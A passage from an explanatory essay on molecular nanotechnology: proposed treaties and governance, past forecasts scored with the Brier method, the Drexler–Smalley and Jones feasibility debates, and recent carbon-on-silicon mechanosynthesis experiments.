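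Such a body would leave no room for Drexler's leading force. *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder, 2006) gave CRN's definition of responsible nanotechnology, which included preventing a monopoly by one nation, one bloc of nations or one multinational corporation. Drexler's cooperating democracies would have been such a bloc. He had also raised the main objection to sharing, that joint development could give each side fearsome weapons and neither side a shield. CRN's answer resembled his own limited assemblers. It proposed nanofactories with built-in restrictions on what they could make. Those restrictions might stop a criminal, but a government with its own laboratories would have a much better chance of removing them.

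Sean Howard, the editor of the journal *Disarmament Diplomacy*, went as far as drafting treaty text. His 2002 article in that journal, *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction*, proposed a treaty for "inner space", his name for the world of atoms and molecules. The first of his two drafts adapted the 1967 Outer Space Treaty almost clause by clause. It would have allowed states to do any peaceful research but banned them from developing, testing or deploying nanotechnological weapons. States would also have had to authorise and supervise private work, accept liability for damage it caused abroad, and open all their facilities to inspectors from other member states.

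The inspection clause in the 1967 treaty applies to stations on the Moon and requires visitors to give reasonable notice. No such stations exist, but universities across North America, Europe and Asia were already doing nanotechnology research when Howard wrote. A few days' notice would also be enough time to wipe a computer or move a microscopic device. Howard acknowledged that there would be a vastly greater range of facilities to inspect, and suggested borrowing from the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. He meant the drafts to start a debate, and conceded that early negotiations were unrealistic. But he saw a risk in waiting, because diplomats would struggle to write rules until they knew what the technology could do, and by then it might be too late to control it.

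### Giving it up

Joy thought "relinquishment" was the only realistic choice. He wanted people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies and to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Howard's second draft put this into legal form. It would have banned all nanotechnological research and engineering, and created an Organisation for the Prohibition of Nanotechnology to run inspections and refer offenders to the United Nations Security Council. Taken literally, the draft would have outlawed much of mainstream nanotechnology as well. Howard expected the money flowing into the field to make regulation more likely than abolition.

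Joy described verification as difficult but "not an unsolvable" problem. Nuclear weapons work had been fairly easy to separate from civilian work, and inspectors could detect radioactivity. The new technologies could not be separated in this way, so inspectors would have to look inside companies and computer networks, and people would lose some privacy. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke it, even if they suffered serious personal consequences. Relinquishment does not require any country to lead or stay ahead of the others, but it fails if even one capable country secretly continues the work.

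In 1986, Drexler had already argued against trying to stop the research. Campaigners can stop research only where governments listen to them, he said, so the most they could do is give a more repressive state the lead. He also saw no natural place for a worldwide ban to draw the line, because biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, each with medical, military or economic benefits.

Joy's best reply was that the United States had given up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. He said the reasoning was that these weapons took enormous effort to create but would then be easy to copy, so an American programme would end up helping rogue states and terrorists. By that reasoning, a country can be safer without a weapon even if its rivals keep working on it.

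This is a good answer to the claim that restraint only makes sense when it is mutual, but biological weapons are a poor comparison for assemblers. The United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet Union's secret germ programme never gave it dominance over anyone. If assemblers were as decisive as Joy's sources believed, one country that cheated successfully might dominate all the others. Joy's hopes for inspection also suffered a setback in 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the biological weapons treaty, partly because it feared that they would expose commercial secrets.

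Treder and Phoenix thought that neither relinquishing the technology nor waiting to develop it would work. It would be too useful for everyone to give up. Phoenix's *Molecular Manufacturing* also argued that it was getting easier to develop, so each year of waiting would leave more groups able to build it, some of them in secret. CRN concluded that responsible development should go ahead quickly, while few others could do it.

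This is hard to reconcile with Treder's estimate that an international administration might take twenty years to create, because a faster technical programme would leave less time to create it. On CRN's own figures, speeding up the administration was more urgent than speeding up the technology. CRN could reply that slowing the responsible developers would not slow anyone else, but that only matters if someone else is close behind, and nobody was in 2003.

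### What governments adopted

The Foresight Guidelines asked the least of governments. They grew out of discussions in the 1990s and a workshop that the Foresight Institute held with the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a related research organisation, and were formalised in 1999 and 2000. Freitas and Merkle trace this approach to Drexler's safeguards and a later paper by Forrest, who suggested that interested parties could agree on safe designs and test methods and write them into technical standards. Among other things, the Guidelines told developers not to build replicators that could copy themselves in the wild.

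The Foresight Guidelines relied on self-regulation, with no inspectors or penalties. They might have restrained a careful company, but a military programme could have ignored them. The best argument for starting this way is that voluntary rules can become official ones. Biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering at a conference in Asilomar, California, in 1975, and the US government issued its own guidelines the next year. No government is known to have issued official rules based on the Foresight Guidelines.

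No government created the administration that CRN proposed or negotiated the treaty that Howard proposed. International cooperation was mostly about mainstream nanotechnology. The *International Dialogue on Responsible Research and Development of Nanotechnology* (2004) records a meeting in Alexandria, Virginia, that June. In 2008 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, began a joint programme with some non-members to test 14 types of nanomaterial for health and environmental risks. Such tests have no bearing on an assembler race. Altmann's proposed limits on particular weapons also dealt with near-term technology.

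Most of the other remedies were never tried, because there were no assemblers to seal in, share or give up. Drexler (2006) wrote in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that there was no need to build tiny self-replicating machines when a desktop factory would do. Some of his containment plan therefore dealt with a device he no longer recommended, although a shield might still be useful against someone who built one on purpose. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* later returned to the subject of shields under the heading "Multipolar Active Shields".

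Governments could have adopted Gubrud's proposals on space and nuclear weapons without waiting for assemblers, but they have adopted neither. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit. Since Gubrud wrote, China, the United States, India and Russia have each shot down one of their own satellites. Every country that had nuclear weapons in 1997 still has them, and North Korea has built its own.

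## When did the forecasters expect it, and how did they score?

By December 2026 nobody had built an assembler or a nanofactory. Even *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026), a sympathetic anniversary article, calls the nanofactory "a long-term goal". Researchers can place single molecules under computer control, but slowly. An AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States spent more than 25 hours moving molecules one by one to make a structure, according to *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026).

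Every forecast that the machines would arrive by a date now past was therefore wrong. The forecasters who were nearly certain did much worse than the few who hedged or attached conditions.

### The dates

Drexler disliked giving dates. At a US Senate hearing in 1992, Senator Al Gore asked him what to expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of support that biotechnology had received. Drexler replied that he could calculate how molecular machinery would behave, but not how fast a research programme would overcome a series of obstacles. He then gave his usual answer, that fifteen years, which meant 2007, "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications.

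His 1986 book is less clear about timing. In *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a 2022 essay, Peter McCluskey reads it as predicting assemblers within 30 years, or by 2016. Hans Moravec, a computer scientist who reviewed the book for *Technology Review*, took Drexler's estimate to be "under fifty years", which would mean before 2036.

CRN's dates are easier to check. In 2002, Phoenix argued that nobody could give a sensible timeline. Early in 2003, CRN said in its founding statements that molecular manufacturing "might" be a reality by 2010, "likely" would be by 2015 and "almost certainly" would be by 2020. That August, in *Molecular Manufacturing*, Phoenix wrote that there was "very little doubt" it would arrive within three decades, and that it might take only ten years. The two 2003 statements are consistent, but the second sounds much less urgent.

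Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, repeated the dates 2015 and 2020. He said that CRN did not claim to predict the future and that he liked the writer David Brin's idea of a public registry of predictions.

Fifteen months later, in *CRN at Five Years Old*, Treder (2008) moved the dates later, writing that the technology might exist by 2010 to 2015, "more plausibly" by 2015 to 2020, and "almost certainly" by 2020 to 2025. The late end of each range was five years later than it had been in 2003, so near-certainty was still 17 years away. Treder was encouraged that mainstream scientists had, he said, moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", but he did not name any.

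Two months earlier, in a CRN press release carried by ScienceBlog as *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution*, he had sounded less sure, calling a 15-year time frame for desktop nanofactories "arguably optimistic". That time frame ended in 2022, so the remark is hard to reconcile with "almost certainly" by 2020 to 2025. CRN also had a motive for predicting early dates. Treder wrote that unless it could show the matter was urgent, people might treat its other positions as only of academic interest. Nothing suggests that he was insincere, but CRN's need to show urgency made it hard for the group to judge the timing impartially.

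The press release announced eight scenarios, which CRN said were not predictions. One of them, published in Nanowerk's *Nano Tomorrows*, was closer to what happened than any of CRN's dates were. In that scenario, sensors and electronics flourished while the original goal of building fabrication systems at the nanoscale "fell by the wayside".

Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), imagined intelligent nanorobots throughout people's bodies and surroundings. The physicist Richard Jones looked back at the book twenty years later in *The slow road to digital matter*. He says Kurzweil expected "full molecular nanotechnology" around 2025 and superhuman AI in 2029. Jones finds the first largely unrealised, but says no one can doubt the huge progress in AI. Brian Wang, who blogs about future technology, predicted molecular manufacturing between 2015 and 2023, a range that has also passed.

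Gubrud was more careful. In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, he said that no race existed and thought assemblers might come within the first few decades of the century. He called it foolish to expect a small team to build them soon. He also predicted that without a compelling threat, "skepticism will rule the day", and researchers would have to justify their work with immediate payoffs. That was a very good forecast of what governments would pay for.

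### Mainstream forecasts

Mihail Roco, an official at the US National Science Foundation and one of the NNI's chief architects, made bold predictions too. In Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* in the mid-2000s, he described four overlapping stages of nanotechnology's development. Passive nanostructures, such as the zinc oxide particles in sunscreens, had begun after 2000. Active ones, such as particles that release a drug when they reach diseased tissue, began in 2005. He expected systems of many nanostructures from around 2010, and "molecular nanosystems" after 2015 to 2020. In these, single molecules would act as devices, much as proteins do in cells, but faster and in a wider range of conditions.

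The first stage was hardly a forecast, since its products were already on sale. The second was arguably a successful one. Jones traces the particles that carried messenger RNA in the Moderna and BioNTech COVID-19 vaccines to earlier research on targeted drug delivery. The fourth stage resembles a cautious version of Drexler's predictions, and the fast, robust systems it describes have not arrived either. But Roco's date for it, "after 2015 to 2020", has no end point, so the forecast can't strictly be proved wrong.

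He also predicted that products incorporating nanotechnology would contribute about $1 trillion to the world economy by 2015, with two million workers in the industry and three times as many in supporting jobs. Whether the $1 trillion forecast came true depends on what is counted. The total is easy to reach if it includes the full price of every phone whose chips have nanoscale parts, but much harder if it includes only the value of those parts.

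Other mainstream figures avoided specific dates. President Clinton said when he announced the NNI in January 2000 that some of its goals would take twenty or more years. In 2006 a National Academy of Sciences committee reviewed Drexler's calculations and identified no specific technical flaws, but it concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency that the systems they described might eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" (quoted in Open Philanthropy's 2015 overview). CRN's 2007 press release listed this review among recent events that made rapid development more likely.

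| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler, as *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast* reads him | 1986 | Assemblers within 30 years | Failed in 2016; Moravec's reading is open until 2036 |
| Drexler | 1992 | Large-scale applications in 15 years "would not be surprising" | Nothing by 2007 |
| Gubrud | 1997 | Possible within the first few decades of the century | Open |
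| CRN, from Treder | 2003 | "Might" by 2010, "likely" by 2015, "almost certainly" by 2020 | Failed |
| Phoenix | 2003 | Perhaps ten years; "very little doubt" within three decades | Nothing by 2013; open until 2033 |
| Kurzweil, from Jones | 2005 | Full molecular nanotechnology around 2025 | Failed |
| Wang | 2000s | Between 2015 and 2023 | Failed |
| Roco, in Scientific American | Mid-2000s | Molecular nanosystems after 2015 to 2020 | Not yet in the form described; no end date |
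| Roco, in Scientific American | Mid-2000s | About $1 trillion from nanotechnology products by 2015 | Depends on what counts |
| CRN, from Treder | 2006 | "Likely by 2015, and almost certainly by 2020" | Failed |
| CRN, from Treder | 2008 | "Almost certainly" by 2020 to 2025 | Failed |

### Scoring CRN

In 1950 the American meteorologist Glenn Brier published a way to grade weather forecasts that works for any forecast giving a probability. The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)<sup>2</sup> over all the claims, where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who is always certain and right scores 0, one who is always certain and wrong scores 1, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25.

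CRN used words, so scoring it means choosing numbers on its behalf. Suppose "likely" means 70 per cent and "almost certainly" means 95 per cent. These are an interpretation, and CRN might have chosen others. The 2006 forecast then scores as follows:

- Molecular manufacturing by 2015: (0.70 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.49
- Molecular manufacturing by 2020: (0.95 − 0)<sup>2</sup> = 0.90
- Average: 0.70

That is far worse than the 0.25 for saying 50 per cent both times. A more lenient reading, with 55 per cent for "likely" and 85 per cent for "almost certainly", still gives 0.51. Any reading that puts both claims above 50 per cent scores worse than 0.25. Adding the 2003 claim that the technology "might" exist by 2010, at 30 per cent, brings the original 0.70 down to 0.49, because a low probability adds only a small penalty when the event doesn't happen.

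CRN's two claims are nearly one claim, since a technology that did not exist in 2020 did not exist in 2015 either, so the score should not be taken as a grade for CRN's judgement in general. Greater confidence made the penalty for the 95 per cent claim almost twice that for the 70 per cent one. If CRN had given a 20 per cent chance by 2020, it would have scored 0.04 on that claim, and it could still have told governments that a one-in-five chance of such a technology was worth preparing for.

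### Forecasts still open

Phoenix's three decades end in August 2033. Taking "very little doubt" to mean 95 per cent as well, he will score 0.0025 if nanofactories exist by then and 0.90 if they do not. Gubrud's "first few decades" has no exact deadline, but on any ordinary reading it has some years left.

Defenders of the early forecasts can say that the predicted dates depended on somebody paying for the work. McCluskey argues that Drexler assumed at least one government could still run something like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo programme. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), Drexler himself did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised and properly focused effort might possibly produce them in that time. None appeared, as he expected, and his claim about a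 focused effort remains untested because nobody made one.

Phoenix also told Open Philanthropy that a decade might be enough, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The other three people it interviewed, including Jones, thought that anything powerful enough to be dangerous was further off. The defence works better for Drexler than for CRN, because CRN said "almost certainly" without making funding a condition.

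More recent estimates are mostly much lower. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024) describes the technology as still in its early stages. Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, guessed in 2022 that advanced nanotechnology had a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. His definition covers molecular manufacturing and anything else with similar abilities. 80,000 Hours repeats his figure and adds that timing is "really hard to say".

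Snodin's guess has two parts. He gave 1 to 2 per cent to the technology arriving without help from transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. For the case where such AI comes first, he multiplied three numbers:

- a 16 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2040
- a 50 per cent chance that advanced nanotechnology is possible at all
- a 40 per cent chance, given both of those, that someone develops it between the AI's arrival and 2040

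The product is about 3 per cent. He called the result very made up and unstable. The 16 per cent now looks low after four years of rapid progress in AI. Raising it to 60 per cent would make the product 12 per cent.

The 40 per cent is harder to improve. Epoch AI complains in *The missing half of AI futurism debates* that almost nobody is estimating how long advanced AI would take to develop particular technologies. Jones doubts that AI will help much if the problem is that Drexler's approach took the wrong lessons from biology.

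Bettors in two prediction markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money, were more optimistic in May 2026. *Will consequential atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2030?* stood at 13 per cent. To count, a system would have to make its own weight in products at least once every three days, for no more than $1,000 a kilogram. *Will complex atomically precise manufacturing systems be developed before 2040?*, which has less demanding criteria, stood at 41 per cent.

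These prices deserve little weight. Each market had about fifteen traders or fewer, and traders have little reason to tie up even play money for years to correct a price. Both questions use Snodin's definitions, and he put the chance that technology meeting the more demanding definition is ever possible at only 5 to 25 per cent. A 13 per cent chance of having it by 2030 is hard to reconcile with that estimate.

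Ten-year forecasts are still appearing, but for different technology. Gao (2026) reported in *专家共议原子级制造* that the physicist Song Fengqi of Nanjing University said in August 2026 that "atomic-scale manufacturing" might see a wave of industrial growth within ten years. His examples included films one atom thick and beams of atom clusters that can process computer chips without damaging them. None of this needs an assembler, so a boom in such products by 2036 would not make the older forecasts correct.

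## Can molecular manufacturing work, and how far has it got?

Nobody has shown that molecular manufacturing is impossible, but laboratory work has not gone beyond the first steps. By 2026 a company in Ottawa could bond carbon atoms to a silicon surface, two at a time, at chosen spots. Its largest published carbon pattern contained 18 atoms, whereas the manipulator arm described in Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) would contain about four million.

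Drexler's supporters have tended to blame this gap on neglect, while his critics have blamed physics and chemistry. The field did get little money, but the scientific problems would probably have slowed even a well-funded programme.

### The design in *Nanosystems*

Drexler asked readers of *Engines of Creation* to take a lot on trust. In *Nanosystems*, he used standard physics to try to show that a factory with molecular parts could work, even if no one yet knew how to build it.

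The factory would run in a sealed vacuum. Its gears, bearings and conveyor belts would be stiff, diamond-like molecules, and pumps in the wall would let in only the raw material. Small tools would bond this material into parts, and larger devices would join the parts into bigger ones until a product of ordinary size came out. Because such small machines can repeat their motions quickly, Drexler expected the factory to make its own weight in goods about a million times faster than an ordinary factory.

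The grant-maker Open Philanthropy listed the book's main figures in 2015. Each tool would place molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres and perform more than a million operations a second. The factory could make a one-kilogram object, or double its own stock of machinery, in less than three hours. Open Philanthropy's staff admitted that they did not fully understand the significance, or even the meaning, of many of the items.

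These figures imply that the factory would need about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> tools. A kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> atoms, and a tool that adds one atom per operation, a million times a second, adds 10<sup>10</sup> atoms in 10<sup>4</sup> seconds. If each tool were an arm of four million atoms, all the arms together would weigh less than half a gram, but making that many would be difficult.

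Drexler worked out some parts of the factory in much more detail than others. He calculated how far heat would shake the tip of the positioning arm, but did not do the same for a complete mechanism. He gave only a broad outline of an electric motor and a rough sketch of the pump for admitting raw material. He discussed possible routes to the factory, but nobody had tested even the first reaction that its tools would have to perform.

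### Fingers, enzymes and water

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering hollow carbon molecules called fullerenes. Smalley had once been less hostile. *Re: Smalley's Objection to MNT feasibility* (Bishop, 1997) quotes him as believing that Drexler's robot assembler "almost certainly will work" at scales above one nanometre. He thought the problem was in the last cubic nanometre, where the reaction happens.

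By September 2001 Smalley's view had hardened, and he wrote in *Scientific American* that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive. He gave two reasons, which he called fat fingers and sticky fingers. The first was that to control a reaction, an assembler would need a finger for every atom around the reaction site, and the fingers, also made of atoms, would not all fit. The second was that an atom might bond to the finger moving it, so that the machine could not let go.

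Drexler and seven colleagues published a rebuttal that year, and he followed it with an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News* printed the letter that December with three others (Baum 2003, *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*). Drexler wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and did not need them, because they would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms are already bonded together. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes also work without fingers.

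Smalley treated this as a concession and challenged the comparison with enzymes. He asked where an assembler would get something like an enzyme and how it would detect when the enzyme was damaged. He also argued that enzymes work in water, so they cannot build anything that is unstable in water, and that living things make no silicon crystals, steel or aluminium. If Drexler meant a kind of enzyme chemistry that worked without water, Smalley wanted him to describe it, because chemists had not found one in centuries.

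Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together, rather than the solvent and random thermal motion that do so in ordinary chemistry. Keeping the molecules apart until they were meant to react would prevent most unwanted reactions. If a reaction still gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring atoms, or make something else.

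In the final letter, Smalley said that an arm pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and an arm controls only a few of the many motions involved. He thought only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

Smalley's finger argument failed because it ruled out a machine that nobody had proposed. His last objection, about how many reactions would work and how reliably, was better, and Drexler had no experiment to cite in reply. Jones, himself a sceptic, wrote in Soft Machines' *Did Smalley deliver a killer blow to Drexlerian MNT?* that Smalley had not. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham and another sceptic, later said that Smalley had "misunderstood key aspects of mechanosynthesis", according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis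 is Progressing Slowly*.

### Jones's six challenges

In 2005, Jones raised more detailed objections in Soft Machines' *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, which lists six problems and suggests research that could test each one.

He began with surfaces, where atoms lack neighbours on one side and often rearrange themselves to compensate. A part a few nanometres across is largely surface, and many of the parts Drexler designed also had strained bonds. Some small diamond clusters form a graphite-like surface layer, so a tiny diamond gear might not remain diamond.

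Covering the surface with hydrogen gives the outer atoms something to bond to. Hydrogen-covered diamond does not rearrange in this way, which is a main reason Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week* calls it by far the best candidate material. A reply in *the hard limits of hard nanotech* gives the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon piece of the diamond lattice surrounded by hydrogen, which melts at 270°C and recrystallises unharmed. That answers the general worry about small diamonds, but adamantane is compact and unstrained, and Jones expected trouble with odder shapes.

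His next problem was heat, which keeps every part of a small machine shaking. If a spring of stiffness *k* holds a part in place at temperature *T*, the part strays from its proper position by a typical distance of

σ = √(*k*<sub>B</sub>*T* / *k*)

where *k*<sub>B</sub> is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the length of a carbon–carbon bond. A mounting a hundred times softer gives 0.2 nanometres, which is longer than the bond. The chance of straying by some larger distance *d* falls roughly as exp(−*kd*²/2*k*<sub>B</sub>*T*), so doubling the stiffness turns an error rate of one in a million into about one in a trillion. This is why designers in the Foresight Institute's circle wanted the stiffest materials they could get.

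Jones accepted Drexler's calculation for the tip of the arm but doubted that it was enough, because the mountings, gears and bearings would shake too. He wanted simulations of whole mechanisms on shaky supports. Defenders correctly replied that microscopes already position single atoms at room temperature, but a microscope is a large, heavy instrument that holds one tip steady at a time.

Jones worried about friction because small machines have a lot of surface for their volume. Where he could compare Drexler's estimates in *Nanosystems* with simulations of sliding diamond, the estimates were much too low. The extra heat would make unstable surfaces more likely to rearrange. Brian Wang, a blogger whose own forecast later failed, suggested under Jones's post that engineers could run the machines slower and cooler. That might well work, but the race warnings depended on speed. A factory that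 ran a hundred times slower than Drexler's would take up to 12 days to double instead of three hours.

The motor had a similar weakness. It relied on electrons jumping across tiny gaps between different materials. The current changes very steeply with the width of the gap, so shaking would affect it greatly. Wang suggested powering early machines with lasers instead.

Jones also asked how a factory could take in raw material without letting in stray water and oxygen, which would react with the machinery and ruin it. Pumps in living cells do something similar, but they are flexible and let some wrong molecules through. Jones required the factory to keep out every stray molecule. When a reader proposed a very good filter, Jones replied that thermodynamics forbids perfect separation by osmosis. So it would be fairer to ask how many stray molecules a factory could let in and still work, and nobody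 had calculated that.

Jones's last challenge concerned the route to molecular manufacturing, on which its supporters disagreed. Freitas wanted to build diamond structures directly with scanning microscopes. Drexler wanted to start with soft, protein-like machines in water and use them to build harder ones. Jones could not see how anyone would get from machines that need water to machines that water would destroy.

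Moriarty examined the direct route by critiquing Freitas's scheme for placing carbon on diamond. Phoenix defended the scheme in a correspondence that ran to 56 pages, according to Soft Machines' *Debating the feasibility of molecular manufacturing*. Introducing the critique in Soft Machines' *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Jones complained that when one system failed, Drexler's supporters proposed another. Each system they gave up took them further from a machine that could make almost anything. The complaint is fair when applied to the grander promises, but it has less force against a factory that works in a single good material, since a country could make a lot of weapons from diamond.

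The two camps were closer than their public quarrel suggested. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research effort led by Freitas and Merkle, added Moriarty's and Jones's points to its own list of unsolved technical problems. But twenty years later, Jones wrote in *The slow road to digital matter* that he did not think people had made much progress on his six points.

### What theory could not settle

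The US Congress asked the National Academies' National Research Council to judge whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used for manufacturing. The council's committee held a workshop in February 2005 and also chose to examine Drexler's more ambitious proposal. The committee found no specific flaw in his calculations but would not rely on them to predict performance.

The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006) explained why the committee found the proposal so hard to judge. Drexler had used accepted science to analyse devices that nobody could yet build, and there were few experiments to check his analysis against. A computer model could show that a structure would be stable, but not how to make it, and the tools that might make it did not exist. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket, published 54 years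 before a rocket reached orbit, and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has yet built.

The committee recommended funding experiments that would connect to the theory, including proof-of-principle studies of the most important steps. This advice made sense because supporters of molecular manufacturing had already done twenty years of calculations.

The Royal Society in London was more dismissive in 2004, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Open Philanthropy noted that the society's report covered the subject in only two pages and relied on very few sources. In its own short investigation in 2015, Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation. The five people it interviewed, sceptics included, generally thought that some form of the technology was possible in principle. Moriarty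 expected it to work for only a limited range of materials. Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science was hard.

### Moving atoms

In 1989, IBM arranged 35 xenon atoms on a nickel surface, but the atoms were held so weakly that the pattern could last only in extreme cold. Scientific American's *Plenty of Room Indeed* warned that being able to move atoms around a prepared surface does not mean being able to build complex structures.

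Covalent bonds, the strong kind that hold diamond together, were harder to control. In the 1990s Joseph Lyding's group at the University of Illinois covered silicon with a single layer of hydrogen atoms and removed chosen ones with current from a microscope tip, a technique called hydrogen lithography. The pattern survives at room temperature, and other chemicals react only at the bare spots. Australian researchers used it to put single phosphorus atoms into silicon, and others have since made transistors that depend on a single atom. But the phosphorus arrives in a gas whose molecules land at random angles. Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, note that the method has given true atomic precision for only a few elements.

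In all of this work, the electric current or the gas does the chemistry, whereas mechanosynthesis requires the motion of the tool to do it. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan pulled single silicon atoms out of a surface, and put atoms back, by pressing gently with the tip of a force microscope. In 2008 Moriarty won a British grant to test mechanosynthesis, and three years later his group reported pushing pairs of silicon atoms from one tilt to the other and back. This was mechanical control of a bond, but it added no atoms to the surface.

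### Carbon on silicon

The most important results so far have come from CBN Nano Technologies, a subsidiary of the Canadian Bank Note Company. Freitas and Merkle have co-authored some of its research. Next Big Future's *Practical Molecular Nanotechnology Tools Proven to Precisely Move Hundreds of Carbon Dimers*, written by an investor in the company, traces the work to a secretive start-up that was hiring in 2009. One of the researchers recalls in Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) that for years the team filed patent applications instead of writing papers. The team's first experimental paper came out in August 2025, so even a dedicated team seems to have needed about 16 years to produce publishable early results.

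The team's main idea was to turn the microscope upside down. Researchers rarely know how the atoms at the end of an ordinary metal tip are arranged, which is a serious problem if the tip has to take part in a reaction. At CBN the workpiece is a flat silicon chip, mounted where the tip would normally be. Below it the chemists scatter tall molecules, each with three legs and a reactive group at the top. A molecule can act as the microscope's tip to image the chip above it, and can then react with the chip. When that molecule is used up, the operator moves the chip over another.

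Barrera and colleagues used this method to remove single hydrogen atoms. They lined up a molecule with the chosen atom, set the voltage to zero and brought the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres. At a distance, the hydrogen would need about 1.2 electronvolts to cross over, nearly fifty times the typical thermal energy at room temperature. As the gap closes, this barrier shrinks to zero and the atom moves, which is mechanosynthesis as Drexler had described it. The transfer worked in 27 of 28 trials.

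Adding atoms is harder. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, pressed a tool carrying two carbon atoms against bare silicon. The carbon bonds to a silicon atom, forming a short chain between the tool and the chip that breaks when the operator pulls them apart. The carbon stays on the chip if the chain breaks at the tool end, but if the silicon atom comes loose, the tool carries that atom away.

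The carbon stayed behind in 107 of 197 attempts, or 54 per cent, which is consistent with Smalley's objections. The bonds at the two ends of the carbon pair have nearly the same strength, about 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, and the outcome also depends on exactly how the atoms move. Because the results were so uncertain, the team could seldom aim for an arrangement that took more than about five steps.

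The researchers then shortened the tool's legs and replaced a germanium atom in the tool with carbon, which strengthened the bond at the tool end to 5.49 electronvolts. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 degrees above absolute zero and all 100 attempts at 77 degrees above it. The researchers had fixed a bad reaction by changing the reactants, as Drexler had told Smalley engineers could do.

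In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result by preparing the surface instead, and the carbon stayed in place. They covered the silicon with hydrogen and used voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms where they wanted a pair of carbon atoms to go. The pair landed correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. They drew an X from nine pairs, and added a second pair on top of a first to make a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before.

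Their longest sequence with full statistics puts two of these chains side by side in four steps, with yields of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent, which gives about a 70 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake. At 93 per cent a step, a hundred placements in a row would succeed about once in 900 tries. Drexler had calculated one error in 10<sup>15</sup> for his arm. Even the perfect record of 163 silicon removals is compatible with a true failure rate of around 2 per cent.

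Better tools should improve these numbers, and an operator can repair some mistakes. Blue and colleagues sometimes knocked a silicon atom loose and then picked it up. But this work is still very far from producing a working arm. If each step added two carbon atoms and took one second, four million atoms would take 23 days. The CBN tools also work only once, while a factory would have to reload its tools millions of times a second. These experiments were all on silicon, at very low temperatures, with a full-sized microscope doing the positioning.

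These results answer part of the 2003 argument. Smalley doubted that anyone could do complex, enzyme-like chemistry with only dry surfaces and a vacuum, and CBN has done simple versions of it that way. His prediction that the list of possible reactions would be short has held up better. So far the company has shown that it can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, add a pair of carbon atoms and lengthen a carbon chain.

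### The soft route

Drexler's preferred starting point has produced more impressive objects. In DNA nanotechnology, which the chemist Ned Seeman founded, researchers design DNA strands that fold themselves into a planned shape. In 2006 Paul Rothemund folded a strand of about 7,000 bases into shapes roughly 100 nanometres across, using more than 200 short strands as staples. A drop of solution can yield billions of copies at once. Ben Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for work on molecular motors, and David Baker shared the 2024 prize for designing new proteins by computer.

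Jones counts the DNA work as a version of digitally specified matter, within a narrow range of materials. He thinks it succeeded because its inventors copied how cells work. They let random motion bring the pieces together, whereas Drexler wanted to suppress it. Speakers on both sides of a 2005 debate in Nottingham, published by Moriarty and others, could agree that viruses and the rotary enzyme ATP synthase prove that intricate molecular machines are possible. These examples are much weaker evidence that rigid machines would work in a vacuum.

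Drexler described to Open Philanthropy a possible bridge between the two, a kind of molecular 3D printer that works in solution. Its head would move in steps of about a nanometre and expose chosen spots on a surface so that building blocks could attach there. He conceded that its parts would be too soft to position small molecules accurately. It would therefore have to build a stiffer machine, which would then build an even stiffer one. Nobody has demonstrated that sequence.

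### Has AI shortened the path?

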